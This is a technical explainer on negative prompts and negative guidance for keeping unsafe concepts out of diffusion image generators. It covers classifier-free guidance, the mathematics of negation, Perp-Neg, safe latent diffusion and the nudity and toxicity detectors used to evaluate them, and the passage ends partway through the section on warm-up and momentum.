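# Negative prompts and negative guidance for suppressing unsafe concepts in image generators

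## How image generators are steered by text

Negative guidance is a family of methods for keeping unwanted concepts, such as nudity or violence, out of the images a text-to-image generator produces. These generators are mostly diffusion models, neural networks that start from random noise and remove a predicted part of it over many steps until an image remains. At each step, negative guidance computes what the same network would predict if the unwanted concept were the prompt, then steers the image away from that prediction. The simplest version is the negative prompt, which many users know as a second text box where they list flaws they don't want in the image. Negative guidance requires no retraining because it uses the same mechanism as ordinary prompts, and that mechanism explains most of its strengths and failures.

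### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random (Gaussian) noise of a randomly chosen strength to a picture and has the network estimate the added noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the sampler subtracts a small part of the prediction, and the cycle repeats on the slightly cleaner result. Removing all the noise at once is extremely hard, as Schramowski, Brack and colleagues explain in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), so most samplers use around 50 steps.

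The noise prediction has a second reading, on which the mathematics of guidance depends. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write it as

ε(z) ≈ −σ ∇ log p(z)

where z is the noisy image, σ the noise level and p(z) the probability of that noisy image. The gradient on the right, known as the score, points towards more probable images. Subtracting the predicted noise is therefore a small step uphill, towards something that looks more like the training data. Ho and Salimans attach a caveat: nothing in the network's design forces its output to be the gradient of any function at all, so descriptions of guidance as "multiplying" or "dividing" probabilities are idealisations.

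Doing all this on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, estimate that an earlier pixel-based model needed about five days on one high-end GPU to produce 50,000 samples. To reduce this, they trained a separate network, an autoencoder, that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and can restore it with little visible loss. With a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The diffusion model denoises this compressed grid, called the latent. When denoising is finished, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in many experiments on negative guidance, works this way.

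### Where the words enter

A text encoder, which is a language model, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. It then passes these embeddings to the denoising network. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that places matching images and captions close together in a shared space.

Inside the denoising network, layers of cross-attention bring the embeddings to bear on the image. Every location in the latent supplies a query vector Q, and every token supplies a key K and a value V. The layer computes

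softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. The product QKᵀ scores how well each location matches each token, and the softmax turns those scores into weights that add up to one across the tokens. Each location then receives the average of the tokens' values under those weights. A by-product is that every token has a map of its weights over the picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays such maps for the words "bear" and "bird" at successive denoising steps.

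Attention maps show only roughly where the object named by a word appears in the picture. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) added up the maps over all layers and steps of Stable Diffusion 2.0 to get one heat map for each word of a prompt like "monkey with hat walking". They then generated images from 100 ordinary captions and 100 captions with the nouns shuffled, outlined every object by hand, and measured the overlap between outline and map. At the best cut-off, the mean overlap was 58 to 65%, compared with roughly 20% for marking the whole picture. That is good for a by-product, but some way from an exact outline, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) also warns against treating attention maps as ground-truth object masks. A safety method that uses the maps to decide where in the picture to act inherits their errors.

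Tang and colleagues also found that words in a prompt interfere with one another. Adjectives attend far beyond the nouns they modify, and changing an adjective alters the entire image even when the layout is held fixed. A prompt for "a giraffe and a zebra" tends to produce only one of the animals. If adding a word changes unrelated parts of the image, subtracting one probably does too, which is a large part of why it is hard to suppress a concept without affecting the rest of the image.

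### Classifier-free guidance

Cross-attention by itself gives the prompt a rather loose grip on the picture. Classifier-free guidance, the method that Ho and Salimans introduced, tightens it. During training the developer replaces the prompt with an empty one, ∅, in a random share of cases, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. In Ho and Salimans's tests on images with class labels, shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well and 50% worked worse. During generation the sampler runs the network twice at every step, once with the user's prompt c and once with ∅, and combines the two predictions:

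ε(∅) + w(ε(c) − ε(∅))

The difference in the brackets is what the prompt contributes. The guidance scale w sets how far to move in that direction. Suppose that at one position in the latent the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At w = 0 the result is 0.20 and the prompt has no effect; at w = 1 it is 0.30, the plain prediction for the prompt. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, well past anything the network predicted in either run. (Ho and Salimans define their w as one less than this, so their 3 is a 4 here.)

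Multiplying out the brackets gives 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.20 = 0.95, which shows that ordinary guidance already subtracts the prediction for no prompt. Ho and Salimans noted this "negative score term" and suggested that it might be useful in other applications. Negative prompting is one such use. It replaces the empty prompt with text for the unwanted concept. This adds no computation because ordinary guidance already runs the network twice, whereas a method that keeps the empty prompt and adds a separate safety term needs a third run.

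Strong guidance makes images less varied even when nobody is trying to suppress anything. When Ho and Salimans raised w from 1 to 5 on small ImageNet images, the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier can label with confidence, rose from about 54 to 260. FID, which measures distance from real images and also reflects lost variety, improved slightly to 1.55 at w = 1.1 and then worsened to 26.2. Individual images became cleaner but more alike, and their colours oversaturated at high settings. Moderate guidance clearly helps with text prompts. Rombach and colleagues used a scale of 1.5 to cut their model's FID on a standard set of captions from 23.3 to 12.6. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still describes guidance as trading diversity for a closer match to the prompt, and any negative guidance operates on top of this tradeoff.

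### Flow-matching models

The newer generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are rectified-flow models, a type of flow matching that *ConceptAttention* (2025) treats as diffusion "for convenience". In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Esser, Kulal and colleagues explain that a rectified flow joins a picture x to a noise sample e by a straight line, z = (1 − t)x + te. The network predicts the velocity along that line, v = e − x, whereas a classic diffusion model predicts the noise. These models promise faster sampling because a straight path allows larger steps. A velocity prediction can be converted into a noise prediction, and vice versa, using e = z + (1 − t)v. Applying the guidance formula to velocities and converting the result gives the same formula for noise predictions, with the same w, because z cancels out of the difference. Guidance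 therefore also works in these models, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use a guidance scale of 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 5 on Z-Image, another flow-matching model. The attention layers are different, however. Text and image tokens form one sequence and attend to each other in both directions, and the attention from image tokens to text tokens serves the function of cross-attention, as Ko, Park and colleagues explain in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026).

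### What counts as unsafe, and the available safeguards

There is no agreed list of unsafe images. Schramowski and colleagues start from a definition written for documenting datasets, under which content is inappropriate if it "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety", and note that OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E reflected the same idea. They turn it into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that judgements of what is inappropriate vary between cultures and change over time. These judgements also depend on the user. A nude in the style of an oil painting may be acceptable to a professional artist but a problem in an application for four-year-olds. Negative guidance is practical here because a short text defines what it suppresses,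 and the operator can edit that text for each setting. A censor could use the same flexibility, and Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who deploys their method to state openly which content it suppresses.

Image generators can produce unsafe images even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. The same researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of a country followed by the word "body", generating 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images contained explicit nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. The training data seems to be the cause. Among the 100 training images closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

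To suppress unsafe concepts, developers can filter the training data, screen prompts before generation, change the model's weights so that it no longer produces a concept (concept erasure, as in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023)), or run a classifier on the finished image and withhold it if flagged. Negative guidance changes the sampling process and leaves the weights unchanged, so the user receives a different image in cases where a filter would return none.

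Each of the alternatives has a weakness. A prompt screen that looks for offensive words is unlikely to flag "japanese body". The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual material out of its training images, but the model still showed the national bias in Schramowski and colleagues' test. Stable Diffusion's output filter works only if the operator leaves it on, and the same researchers found a public website that returned images the filter would have withheld. Writing "no" or "without" into the prompt can make the unwanted thing appear more often than not mentioning it at all, according to earlier studies that Ko and colleagues cite.

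A more recent option is to stop generation midway. Li and colleagues train a linear classifier on the difference between the network's internal activations with and without the prompt, recorded at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. Classifier-free guidance already runs the network both ways. With the threshold set to reject 5% of harmless prompts, the classifier caught 92 to 96% of unsafe ones on average across five generators, so the two runs evidently contain a good deal of information about unsafe content early on.

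### Detectors and metrics

Almost every claim that a method "removes nudity" relies on NudeNet, an automatic detector that finds body parts in an image, labels each as covered or exposed, and gives each label a confidence score. Researchers differ in which labels they count as nudity and what minimum confidence they require. Schramowski and colleagues count only exposed genitalia. *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine exposed classes, including feet, armpits and belly, at a confidence of 0.6. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX to match earlier papers, and for one collection of adversarial prompts it switches to an older version of the detector with four classes. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower settings produce many false alarms. An image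 whose most explicit region scores 0.5 would therefore count as nude at the 0.45 threshold but not at the higher ones.

The choice of labels matters just as much. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) lists what NudeNet detected in images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts likely to yield inappropriate images. Of 809 detections, 424 were armpits, bellies or feet. Each detection is a body part, and one image can contain several, so the number of detections doesn't give the share of images affected. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested NudeNet on images chosen so that the nudity was easy to see, and measured an overall accuracy of only 68 to 73%, with both misses and false alarms. A gap of a few points between two methods on NudeNet is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

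Most papers use the Q16 classifier to detect violence, hate and the other unsafe categories. Q16 is named after a question about offensive content in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) started with CLIP and used images that people had rated for moral acceptability to learn two prompts, one for acceptable and one for inappropriate content. The classifier assigns a new image to the prompt that it matches better. Its threshold is conservative, so it tends to flag borderline images. Schramowski and colleagues call an image inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. They estimate that this combination has a false-positive rate of roughly 9%, the share of images still flagged under their strongest setting, so a method that scores 9% on that test may have little left to remove. *SHIFT* uses the same rule with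 its nine body parts, so a picture of bare feet can count as inappropriate.

When prompts are written to defeat the safeguard, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts, or of the images they yield, that a detector judges unsafe. If 30 of 100 such prompts yield a flagged image, the rate is 30%, and lower is safer. The rate is subject to all the detector's weaknesses. A method that ruins the image also scores well, because the detector finds nothing unsafe in it, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* warns that a low flag rate can arise this way. Some recent papers therefore use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, to judge the concept and the image quality separately. Ko and colleagues' model agreed with human annotators 91% of the time on whether a concept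 was absent.

The older way to catch wrecked pictures is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). One passes two sets of images through an image-recognition network called Inception, summarises each set of features by its mean m and covariance Σ, and computes

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means that the two sets of images are statistically more alike. FID reflects realism and variety when the second set is real photographs, commonly 30,000 from the COCO collection. It reflects how much the safeguard changed the output when the second set comes from the same model without the safeguard. The feature extractor also varies, and Esser and colleagues compute their FID on CLIP features.

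FID does not measure whether an image matches its prompt, but the CLIP score does. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed it for judging captions without human-written references. CLIP turns the image and the text into vectors. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) gives the score as 2.5 × max(cos, 0), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so a cosine of 0.28 gives a score of 0.70. A higher score means a closer match, though Schramowski and colleagues report a CLIP distance, for which lower means closer. A safeguard that lowers the score on harmless prompts is doing damage. On a prompt that explicitly asks for nudity, the score should fall, because an image that matched the prompt would mean the safeguard had failed.

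## Mathematical analysis: what subtracting a prediction does

Subtracting a concept behaves quite differently from ordinary guidance, even though it looks like the same operation with a minus sign. Ordinary guidance moves the image towards a region where images of the concept exist, whereas subtraction only moves it away from a region, and the formula doesn't specify where it should go instead.

### Dividing by a probability

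The idea comes from energy-based models, which are networks that give every image a number, its energy E(x), that is low when the image shows a certain concept. The energy defines a probability p(x) ∝ e^(−E(x)), so adding the energies of two concepts multiplies their probabilities and favours images that show both. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, excluded a concept by flipping the sign of its energy, which divides by its probability:

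p(x | c, not n) ∝ p(x|c) / p(x|n)^α

The wanted concept c is necessary because dividing by p(x|n) alone gives the highest scores to the images least like n. The scores then add up to infinity, so there is no distribution to sample from. In practice this produced chaotic textures. The same researchers point out that negation needs a context to be useful. For example, the opposite of "alive" may be "dead", but not "inanimate".

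One test of the operation used rendered scenes of simple objects, with a classifier to check position and colour. When only the position was specified, the object had the colour being tested 20.1% of the time. Even in this simple setting, negating that colour only lowered the figure to 9.6%, and it also reduced the accuracy of the position, an unrelated property, from 98.4% to 87.2%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, carried negation over to diffusion models. A diffusion model doesn't output an energy, but its noise prediction is roughly the gradient of one, and taking gradients of logarithms turns a division into a subtraction. Their target is p(x)·p(x|c)/p(x|n), and their sampler uses

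ε(∅) + w(ε(c) − ε(n))

with one scale w for both concepts. Armandpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2023), in *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm*, give the unwanted concept its own exponent. For a single prompt, their target becomes

p(x|c) · [p(x)/p(x|n)]^η

and the matching noise prediction is ε(c) − η(ε(n) − ε(∅)).

By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x|n)/p(x) is proportional to p(n|x), the probability that image x shows the unwanted concept, so the formula divides each image's probability by p(n|x)^η. If one image has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing nudity and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance, both are practically harmless, but at η = 1 the formula raises the second image's probability tenfold relative to the first's. This effect grows without limit as p(n|x) approaches zero, which causes most of the problems with fixed-strength negative guidance.

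### The separate negative term and the negative prompt

With the guidance scale w included, the formula for a separate negative term is

ε(∅) + w(ε(c) − ε(∅)) − η(ε(n) − ε(∅))

The negative prompt instead puts ε(n) where ordinary guidance has ε(∅):

ε(n) + w(ε(c) − ε(n)) = wε(c) − (w − 1)ε(n)

Setting η = w − 1 in the first formula cancels the ε(∅) terms and gives the second formula. A negative prompt is therefore equivalent to a separate negative term whose strength is always the guidance scale minus one, or 6.5 at w = 7.5.

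In the earlier numerical example, the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt, 0.30 with it, and 0.95 after guidance at w = 7.5. If the prediction for the unwanted concept is 0.24, a separate term with η = 1 lowers the result to 0.91, while a negative prompt lowers it to 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.24 = 0.69.

Raising w to make images follow their prompts more closely also strengthens the suppression, whether or not the operator intends it. At w = 1 the negative prompt drops out of the formula, which is a problem for few-step models because they usually sample without guidance.

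Things get worse when the user asks for exactly what the operator wants to suppress. If c and n are the same text, the formula with a separate term reduces to

ε(∅) + (w − η)(ε(n) − ε(∅))

If the prompt and the negative text are identical, then with w = 7.5 and η = 1 the sampler still moves towards the unwanted concept at a scale of 6.5. Liu and colleagues' formula sets η = w, so the two terms cancel and the model generates as if there were no prompt. A negative prompt gives w − η = 1, so the sampler follows the unamplified prediction for the unwanted concept. The sampler moves away from the concept only if η is larger than w. Real prompts rarely match the negative text word for word, but the closer they are to it, the more of the negative term cancels the user's request.

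Papers use these names and weights inconsistently. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) uses "negative prompting" for the separate term with a fixed weight, so a result about negative prompting there doesn't automatically apply to the text box that most users know. Papers also put the weight in different places. *Instant3D* (2023), a paper on generating 3D objects, gives a formula in which w also multiplies the negative term, so a negative weight of 1 at w = 7.5 corresponds to η = 7.5 here. A direct comparison of weights from two papers can therefore be off by a large factor.

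### Overshoot in one dimension

An example that can be solved by hand shows the effect of the unlimited reward. Let an "image" be a single number x. Images in general are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4, images that match the prompt with mean 1 and variance 1, and images of the unwanted concept with mean 2 and variance 1. The wanted and unwanted images overlap heavily, as images of "a person on a beach" and "nudity" might.

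Take w = 1, so that only the negative term modifies the prompt's own distribution. Multiplying and dividing normal densities adds and subtracts their precisions (one over the variance), which gives the target a precision of 1 + η/4 − η = 1 − 0.75η. Its mean is

(1 − 2η) / (1 − 0.75η)

With η = 0 this is the prompt's distribution, centred on 1. At η = 0.5 the mean has moved to 0 and the variance has grown to 1.6, which seems a reasonable response to an unwanted concept at 2. At η = 1 the variance is 4 and the mean is −4, which is five of the prompt's standard deviations from what the user asked for and in a region where images of any sort are fairly rare. At η = 1.2 the mean reaches −14. When η is 4/3 or more, the precision is zero or negative and no valid density exists.

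The slide is fast because the push grows with distance. The gradient of log[p(x)/p(x|n)] is 0.75x − 2, so the push has a strength of 0.5 at x = 2, in the middle of the unwanted images, 2 at x = 0, and 5 at x = −4. The pull back towards the prompt also has a strength of 5 at x = −4, so the two balance there when η = 1.

Amplifying the prompt allows a larger η, since a density exists in this example as long as η stays below w + 1/3. At w = 7.5, a separate term with η = 1 moves the mean only from 1.28 to 1.07. The negative prompt at the same w has η = 6.5 and puts the mean at −5.5, while the shared scale of Liu and colleagues puts it at −30. These figures are not forecasts, because real images have many thousands of dimensions and many clusters, but they show that a modest change in η or a different formula can turn a weak effect into a ruinous one.

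Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, found the same pattern in two dimensions. They trained small flow models on wanted and unwanted clusters of points, then guided sampling with a constant weight, using a formula equivalent to the negative prompt. Samples stayed near the unwanted clusters when guidance was weak and overshot into areas where the wanted distribution has almost no points when it was strong. None of the constant weights they tried reliably separated the wanted clusters from the unwanted ones.

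### What the sampler draws instead

The analysis so far assumes that the sampler draws from the target density, but it generally doesn't, even when that density exists. In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) trace the mismatch to the order in which densities are blurred and combined. At each noise level, the sampler needs the score of the target after noise has blurred it, but negative guidance combines the scores of separate distributions that have each already been blurred. Blurring a product or quotient of densities is not the same as multiplying or dividing blurred densities, except when no noise is left.

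The one-dimensional example makes the size of the error visible. At η = 1 the target has mean −4 and variance 4. After adding noise of variance s, its true score is

−4/(4 + s) − x/(4 + s)

Combining the three blurred distributions gives instead

−1/(1 + s) − x/(4 + s)

The second terms are identical. The first terms, which push the image to the left, agree at s = 0, but at s = 4 the sampler applies a push of 0.2 when the correct push is 0.5. At very high noise it applies only a quarter of the correct push. Following this score from pure noise to the end, in arbitrarily small steps, gives a mean of about −1.5 with a deterministic sampler and about −1.8 with one that adds fresh noise at each step. Neither mean reaches −4, and the result depends on the sampler, even though the formula does not specify one.

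Ordinary classifier-free guidance has this problem too. Du and colleagues show that, with a scale above 1, it doesn't sample from the sharpened distribution that many descriptions attribute to it. Even when no valid density exists, the sampler runs its set number of steps and returns an image, so the operator gets no warning.

Their remedy is to take several small moves along the combined score at each noise level, each with a little fresh noise, before going on to the next level. This is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The combined blurred densities lead to the right target at zero noise, so a sampler that follows each of them closely reaches that target. On products of two-dimensional distributions, the average log-likelihood of the samples under the target rose from −6.47 with ordinary sampling to 1.79 with the simplest correction. Using the same computation for more ordinary steps raised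 it only to −2.92. On ImageNet photographs, where a classifier guided the model, the share of images recognised as the requested class rose from 18.6% to 65.8%, and to 89.9% with a correction that gives the moves momentum.

The researchers also negated one synthetic distribution with another. Ordinary sampling again missed the target, while a corrected sampler came close. None of their tests concerned safety, and the correction can make generation five times slower. It also fixes only the sampling error. In the example above, a perfect sampler would land at −4, further from the user's request than the ordinary sampler. If the target is badly chosen, more accurate sampling may well produce worse images.

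### Exact negation

A better target follows from asking what "images without the concept" means. Begin with all images and remove each in proportion to the probability that it shows n. What remains has the density

p(x) · (1 − p(n|x))

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this expression. The factor 1 − p(n|x) can never exceed 1, so a valid density always exists, and the factor barely rises once the concept is already unlikely. For example, lowering the chance of nudity from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the factor only from 0.999 to 0.9999.

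To turn the expression into guidance, take the gradient of the logarithm of the new factor and apply the chain rule:

∇ log(1 − p(n|x)) = −[p(n|x) / (1 − p(n|x))] · ∇ log p(n|x)

By Bayes' rule, ∇ log p(n|x) equals ∇ log p(x|n) − ∇ log p(x), which the model already supplies as the difference between two noise predictions. The guided prediction is therefore

ε(∅) − [p(n|x) / (1 − p(n|x))] · (ε(n) − ε(∅))

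The direction is the same as before, but the odds that the current image shows the unwanted concept replace the constant weight η. The weight is 0.01 at a probability of 1%, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. A constant weight of 1 would be right only when the probability is 50%.

Suppose that one image in five in the one-dimensional example shows the unwanted concept. The table compares the push from a constant η = 1 with the push from the exact formula. Negative numbers mean a push to the left, away from the unwanted images around 2.

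| Position x | Probability of the unwanted concept | Push with constant η = 1 | Push with exact odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | −0.50 | −0.97 |
| 1 | 27% | −1.25 | −0.47 |
| 0 | 5% | −2.00 | −0.11 |
| −2 | 0.02% | −3.50 | −0.001 |
| −4 | practically 0 | −5.00 | practically 0 |

A constant weight pushes least in the middle of the unwanted images and hardest where there is nothing left to remove, which is the opposite of what is needed. A safety filter that applies it to every request will therefore also push an image of a bowl of fruit away from nudity, possibly strongly.

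Exact negation also avoids the noise problem from the previous section. The full set of images is a mixture of those with the concept and those without it. Adding noise to a mixture gives the mixture of the two noised parts, so subtracting one part leaves the other correct at every noise level. Koulischer and colleagues checked this on one-dimensional mixtures of normal distributions, where they could calculate the odds exactly. When they used the odds as the weight, guiding away from one peak gave the same result as guiding towards the remaining peaks, while a constant weight completely failed to reproduce the target. They caution that their peaks were few and well separated, that real images form a far more complicated distribution, and that fixed negative guidance has proved useful on real images despite its flaws.

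A diffusion model doesn't output p(n|x), so Koulischer and colleagues estimate it during generation by comparing how well the predictions with and without the concept account for each step. *Concept Removal Guidance* points out that any such estimate is sensitive to error at high probabilities, where the odds rise steeply. Estimating 95% when the true value is 90% roughly doubles the weight, from 9 to 19, and estimating 99.5% when the true value is 99% also roughly doubles it, from 99 to 199. At the start of generation, the image is nearly pure noise and reveals almost nothing about its final content, so the probability is simply the concept's overall frequency. For a rare concept, the weight is therefore low and exact negation does little in the first steps, unless the user's prompt already makes the concept likely.

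With a prompt c and an unwanted concept n, the exact target is p(x|c)·(1 − p(n|x, c)). Its gradient requires a noise prediction for the prompt and the unwanted concept together, such as "a person on a beach, nude". Practical methods use the prediction for the unwanted concept alone, which is another approximation.

Liao and colleagues reach a similar weight from a different starting point. They subtract densities where composable diffusion divides them, and aim at

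(1 + α)·p(x|c) − α·p(x|n)

With r for the ratio p(x|n)/p(x|c), the weight on the difference between the two predictions becomes αr / (1 + α − αr). If the wanted distribution is the set of all images and α is the overall odds of the concept, this is again exact negation. The formula also covers unwanted images outside the wanted distribution. Where these images dominate, the subtraction gives a negative number, which can't be a probability. Liao and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that almost no path from the starting noise enters such a region. In their two-dimensional tests, where they knew the ratio exactly, the method avoided the unwanted clusters and still covered the wanted ones. But the proof applies to continuous motion. With a finite number of steps, the denominator can come close to zero and the weight can become very large, so Liao and colleagues set a floor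 under the denominator and optionally cap the weight. These fixes are sensible, but a sampler that uses them no longer follows the equations in the proof.

### Overlapping concepts and Perp-Neg

The direction of the push matters as well as its weight. The composable formula assumes that the wanted and unwanted concepts are independent given the image, but Armandpour and colleagues argue that this rarely holds for negative prompts. When the main object of a prompt, such as an armchair or a horse, also appeared in the negative prompt, plain subtraction removed the object from the picture.

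Their method, Perp-Neg, subtracts only the part of the unwanted direction that is perpendicular to the wanted one. Write Δc for ε(c) − ε(∅) and Δn for ε(n) − ε(∅). The guided prediction is

ε(∅) + wΔc − η(Δn − (⟨Δc, Δn⟩/‖Δc‖²)·Δc)

where ⟨Δc, Δn⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far the two directions agree. Take Δc = (1, 0) and Δn = (0.8, 0.6), with both weights at 1. Plain subtraction gives (0.2, −0.6), so four fifths of the prompt's contribution is gone, and with η above 1.25 the result would point away from the prompt. Perp-Neg first splits Δn into (0.8, 0), which runs along the prompt's direction, and (0, 0.6), which is perpendicular to it. Subtracting only the second part gives (1, −0.6), and the prompt keeps its full strength.

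The researchers tested this on camera angles, where prompts overlap heavily. For example, "a panda, back view" and "a panda, front view" differ in one word. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate 50 images per prompt for a panda, a lion and a peacock, with the other views as negative prompts. They then judged by hand which images were realistic and showed the requested view.

| Method | Side view correct | Back view correct |
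|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 42.0% | 14.6% |
| Plain subtraction | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Perp-Neg | 73.1% | 40.4% |

Plain subtraction did far worse than no negative prompt at all, partly because the animal sometimes vanished or dissolved into artefacts. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used three animals and successes were picked by hand, but the gaps are large. Perp-Neg helped less with a harder task, generating 3D objects that don't have a face on every side. Over six prompts with 14 attempts each, it produced 17 correct objects, compared with 6 without it.

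Perp-Neg lacks a probability model like the one behind exact negation. Armandpour and colleagues present the perpendicular part as a natural geometric stand-in for the "independent" part of a concept, but perpendicular directions in the latent are not guaranteed to be unrelated in meaning. Perp-Neg also leaves open how large the negative weight should be. *Instant3D* describes this choice as critical to Perp-Neg's success and adjusts the weight for each sample according to how severe the object's extra-face problem is.

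Perp-Neg has a more basic limitation as a safeguard, because it preserves the effect of the user's prompt even when that prompt should be overridden. If someone explicitly asks for nudity, Δc and Δn point in nearly the same direction, which leaves little to subtract. At an overlap of 0.8, as in the example, the perpendicular part has 60% of the length of Δn. At 0.95 it has about 31%, and when the prompt is identical to the unwanted concept it is zero, so Perp-Neg applies the user's guidance at full strength without any suppression. Perp-Neg is therefore much better suited to cases like the beach photograph, where nudity is an unrequested extra, than to direct requests.

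## Safe latent diffusion and semantic guidance

Perp-Neg and the formulas before it apply a single weight to the whole latent. Safe latent diffusion (SLD), the method of Schramowski and colleagues, sets a separate weight for each number in the latent at every step, and subtracts the unwanted concept only from the numbers that a rule selects. In most settings, it subtracts nothing during the first steps. The aim is to change one part of a picture and keep the rest, although the selection rule is cruder than this aim suggests.

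### Three predictions and a safety term

SLD runs the network three times per step: with the empty prompt, with the user's prompt c, and with a safety concept n, which is a text naming everything the operator wants to suppress. The sampler then uses

ε(∅) + w(ε(c) − ε(∅) − γ)

where γ is the safety term. Leaving out momentum, which comes later, the term is

γ = μ · (ε(n) − ε(∅))

The factor μ has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in the latent. Where μ is 0, the sampler follows ordinary guidance. Where μ is 1, two of the ε(∅) terms cancel, leaving ε(∅) + w(ε(c) − ε(n)), which is Liu and colleagues' formula for composable diffusion.

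The safety term is inside the brackets, so the guidance scale w multiplies it too. The weight η on the negative term is then wμ, which is 7.5 for a fully active element at w = 7.5. A negative prompt at the same scale has a weight of 6.5. SLD is therefore no weaker than a negative prompt on the elements it changes. If it alters the picture less, it does so because it acts on fewer elements and in fewer steps.

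### Which elements, and how strongly

μ depends on two settings, a threshold λ and a safety scale s. For each element, the sampler computes the difference d = ε(c) − ε(n). If d is at or above λ, μ is 0; otherwise, μ is s|d|, capped at 1. Schramowski and colleagues intend the threshold to identify the elements where the prompt would steer the image towards the unwanted concept. They cap μ because predictions outside the range of the training data produce artefacts.

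The formula printed in the paper contradicts this account, but it is almost certainly a misprint. It gives the factor as max(1, |φ|), with φ = s·d, which would make 1 the smallest possible value instead of the largest. According to the text, the factor is clipped, so the scale can be arbitrarily high, and a higher scale only sets more values to 1. That description fits min(1, |φ|), not max. The recommended scales also support min. With s = 5000 and a difference of −0.1, the printed formula would give a factor of 500, which the guidance scale would then multiply again. The pseudo-code in the appendix repeats the printed formula, but it is weak evidence because it also lacks a plus sign in the momentum update and omits ε(∅) from the final sum.

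The arithmetic for one element shows what the threshold does. Suppose the network predicts 0.010 with the empty prompt, 0.020 with the user's prompt and 0.015 with the safety concept, and w is 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives

0.010 + 7.5 × (0.020 − 0.010) = 0.085

The difference d is 0.020 − 0.015 = 0.005. SLD's Medium setting has a threshold of 0.01 and a scale of 1000. The difference is below the threshold, so the element is active. Its factor would be 1000 × 0.005 = 5, which the cap reduces to 1. The safety term is then 0.015 − 0.010 = 0.005, and the result is

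0.010 + 7.5 × (0.010 − 0.005) = 0.0475

The Weak setting has a threshold of 0, and the difference is above it, so the element stays at 0.085. A negative prompt would give 0.0525, close to the Medium result. The printed max formula would give −0.1025 at Medium, which is larger in magnitude than the original value and has the opposite sign.

In practice the capped scale is close to an on/off switch. At s = 1000, any difference larger than 0.001 in either direction reaches the cap. But in elements where the user's prompt and the safety concept lead to almost the same prediction, d and μ are both close to 0, so SLD hardly acts. This is an odd property for a safeguard, though at high scales it affects only a narrow range of differences.

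A larger weakness is that the threshold depends on the sign of d. In the mirror image of the example, the predictions are 0.010 for the empty prompt, 0.000 for the user's prompt and 0.005 for the safety concept. In both cases the user's prompt moves the element by 0.010 and the safety concept moves it half as far in the same direction. The Weak setting ignores the element in the original example but acts at full strength on the mirrored one, because d is now −0.005. A higher number in the latent isn't safer than a lower one, so there is no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

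The sign rule also makes the selection less targeted. If the differences between the predictions for two unrelated prompts scatter evenly around zero, about half of all elements pass a threshold of 0, even when the prompt is "a bowl of fruit". The Medium setting passes somewhat more than half. The other part of the safety term, ε(n) − ε(∅), limits the damage because it is small wherever the safety concept makes little difference to the prediction.

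### Warm-up and momentum

SLD leaves out the safety term for a set number of initial steps, called the warm-up. Early steps set the image's overall composition and later steps fill in detail, so a long warm-up preserves the composition and limits SLD to changing details. Schramowski and colleagues warn that a large safety scale applied early could cause major changes before important parts of the image exist. They recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps, and never more than half of the total.

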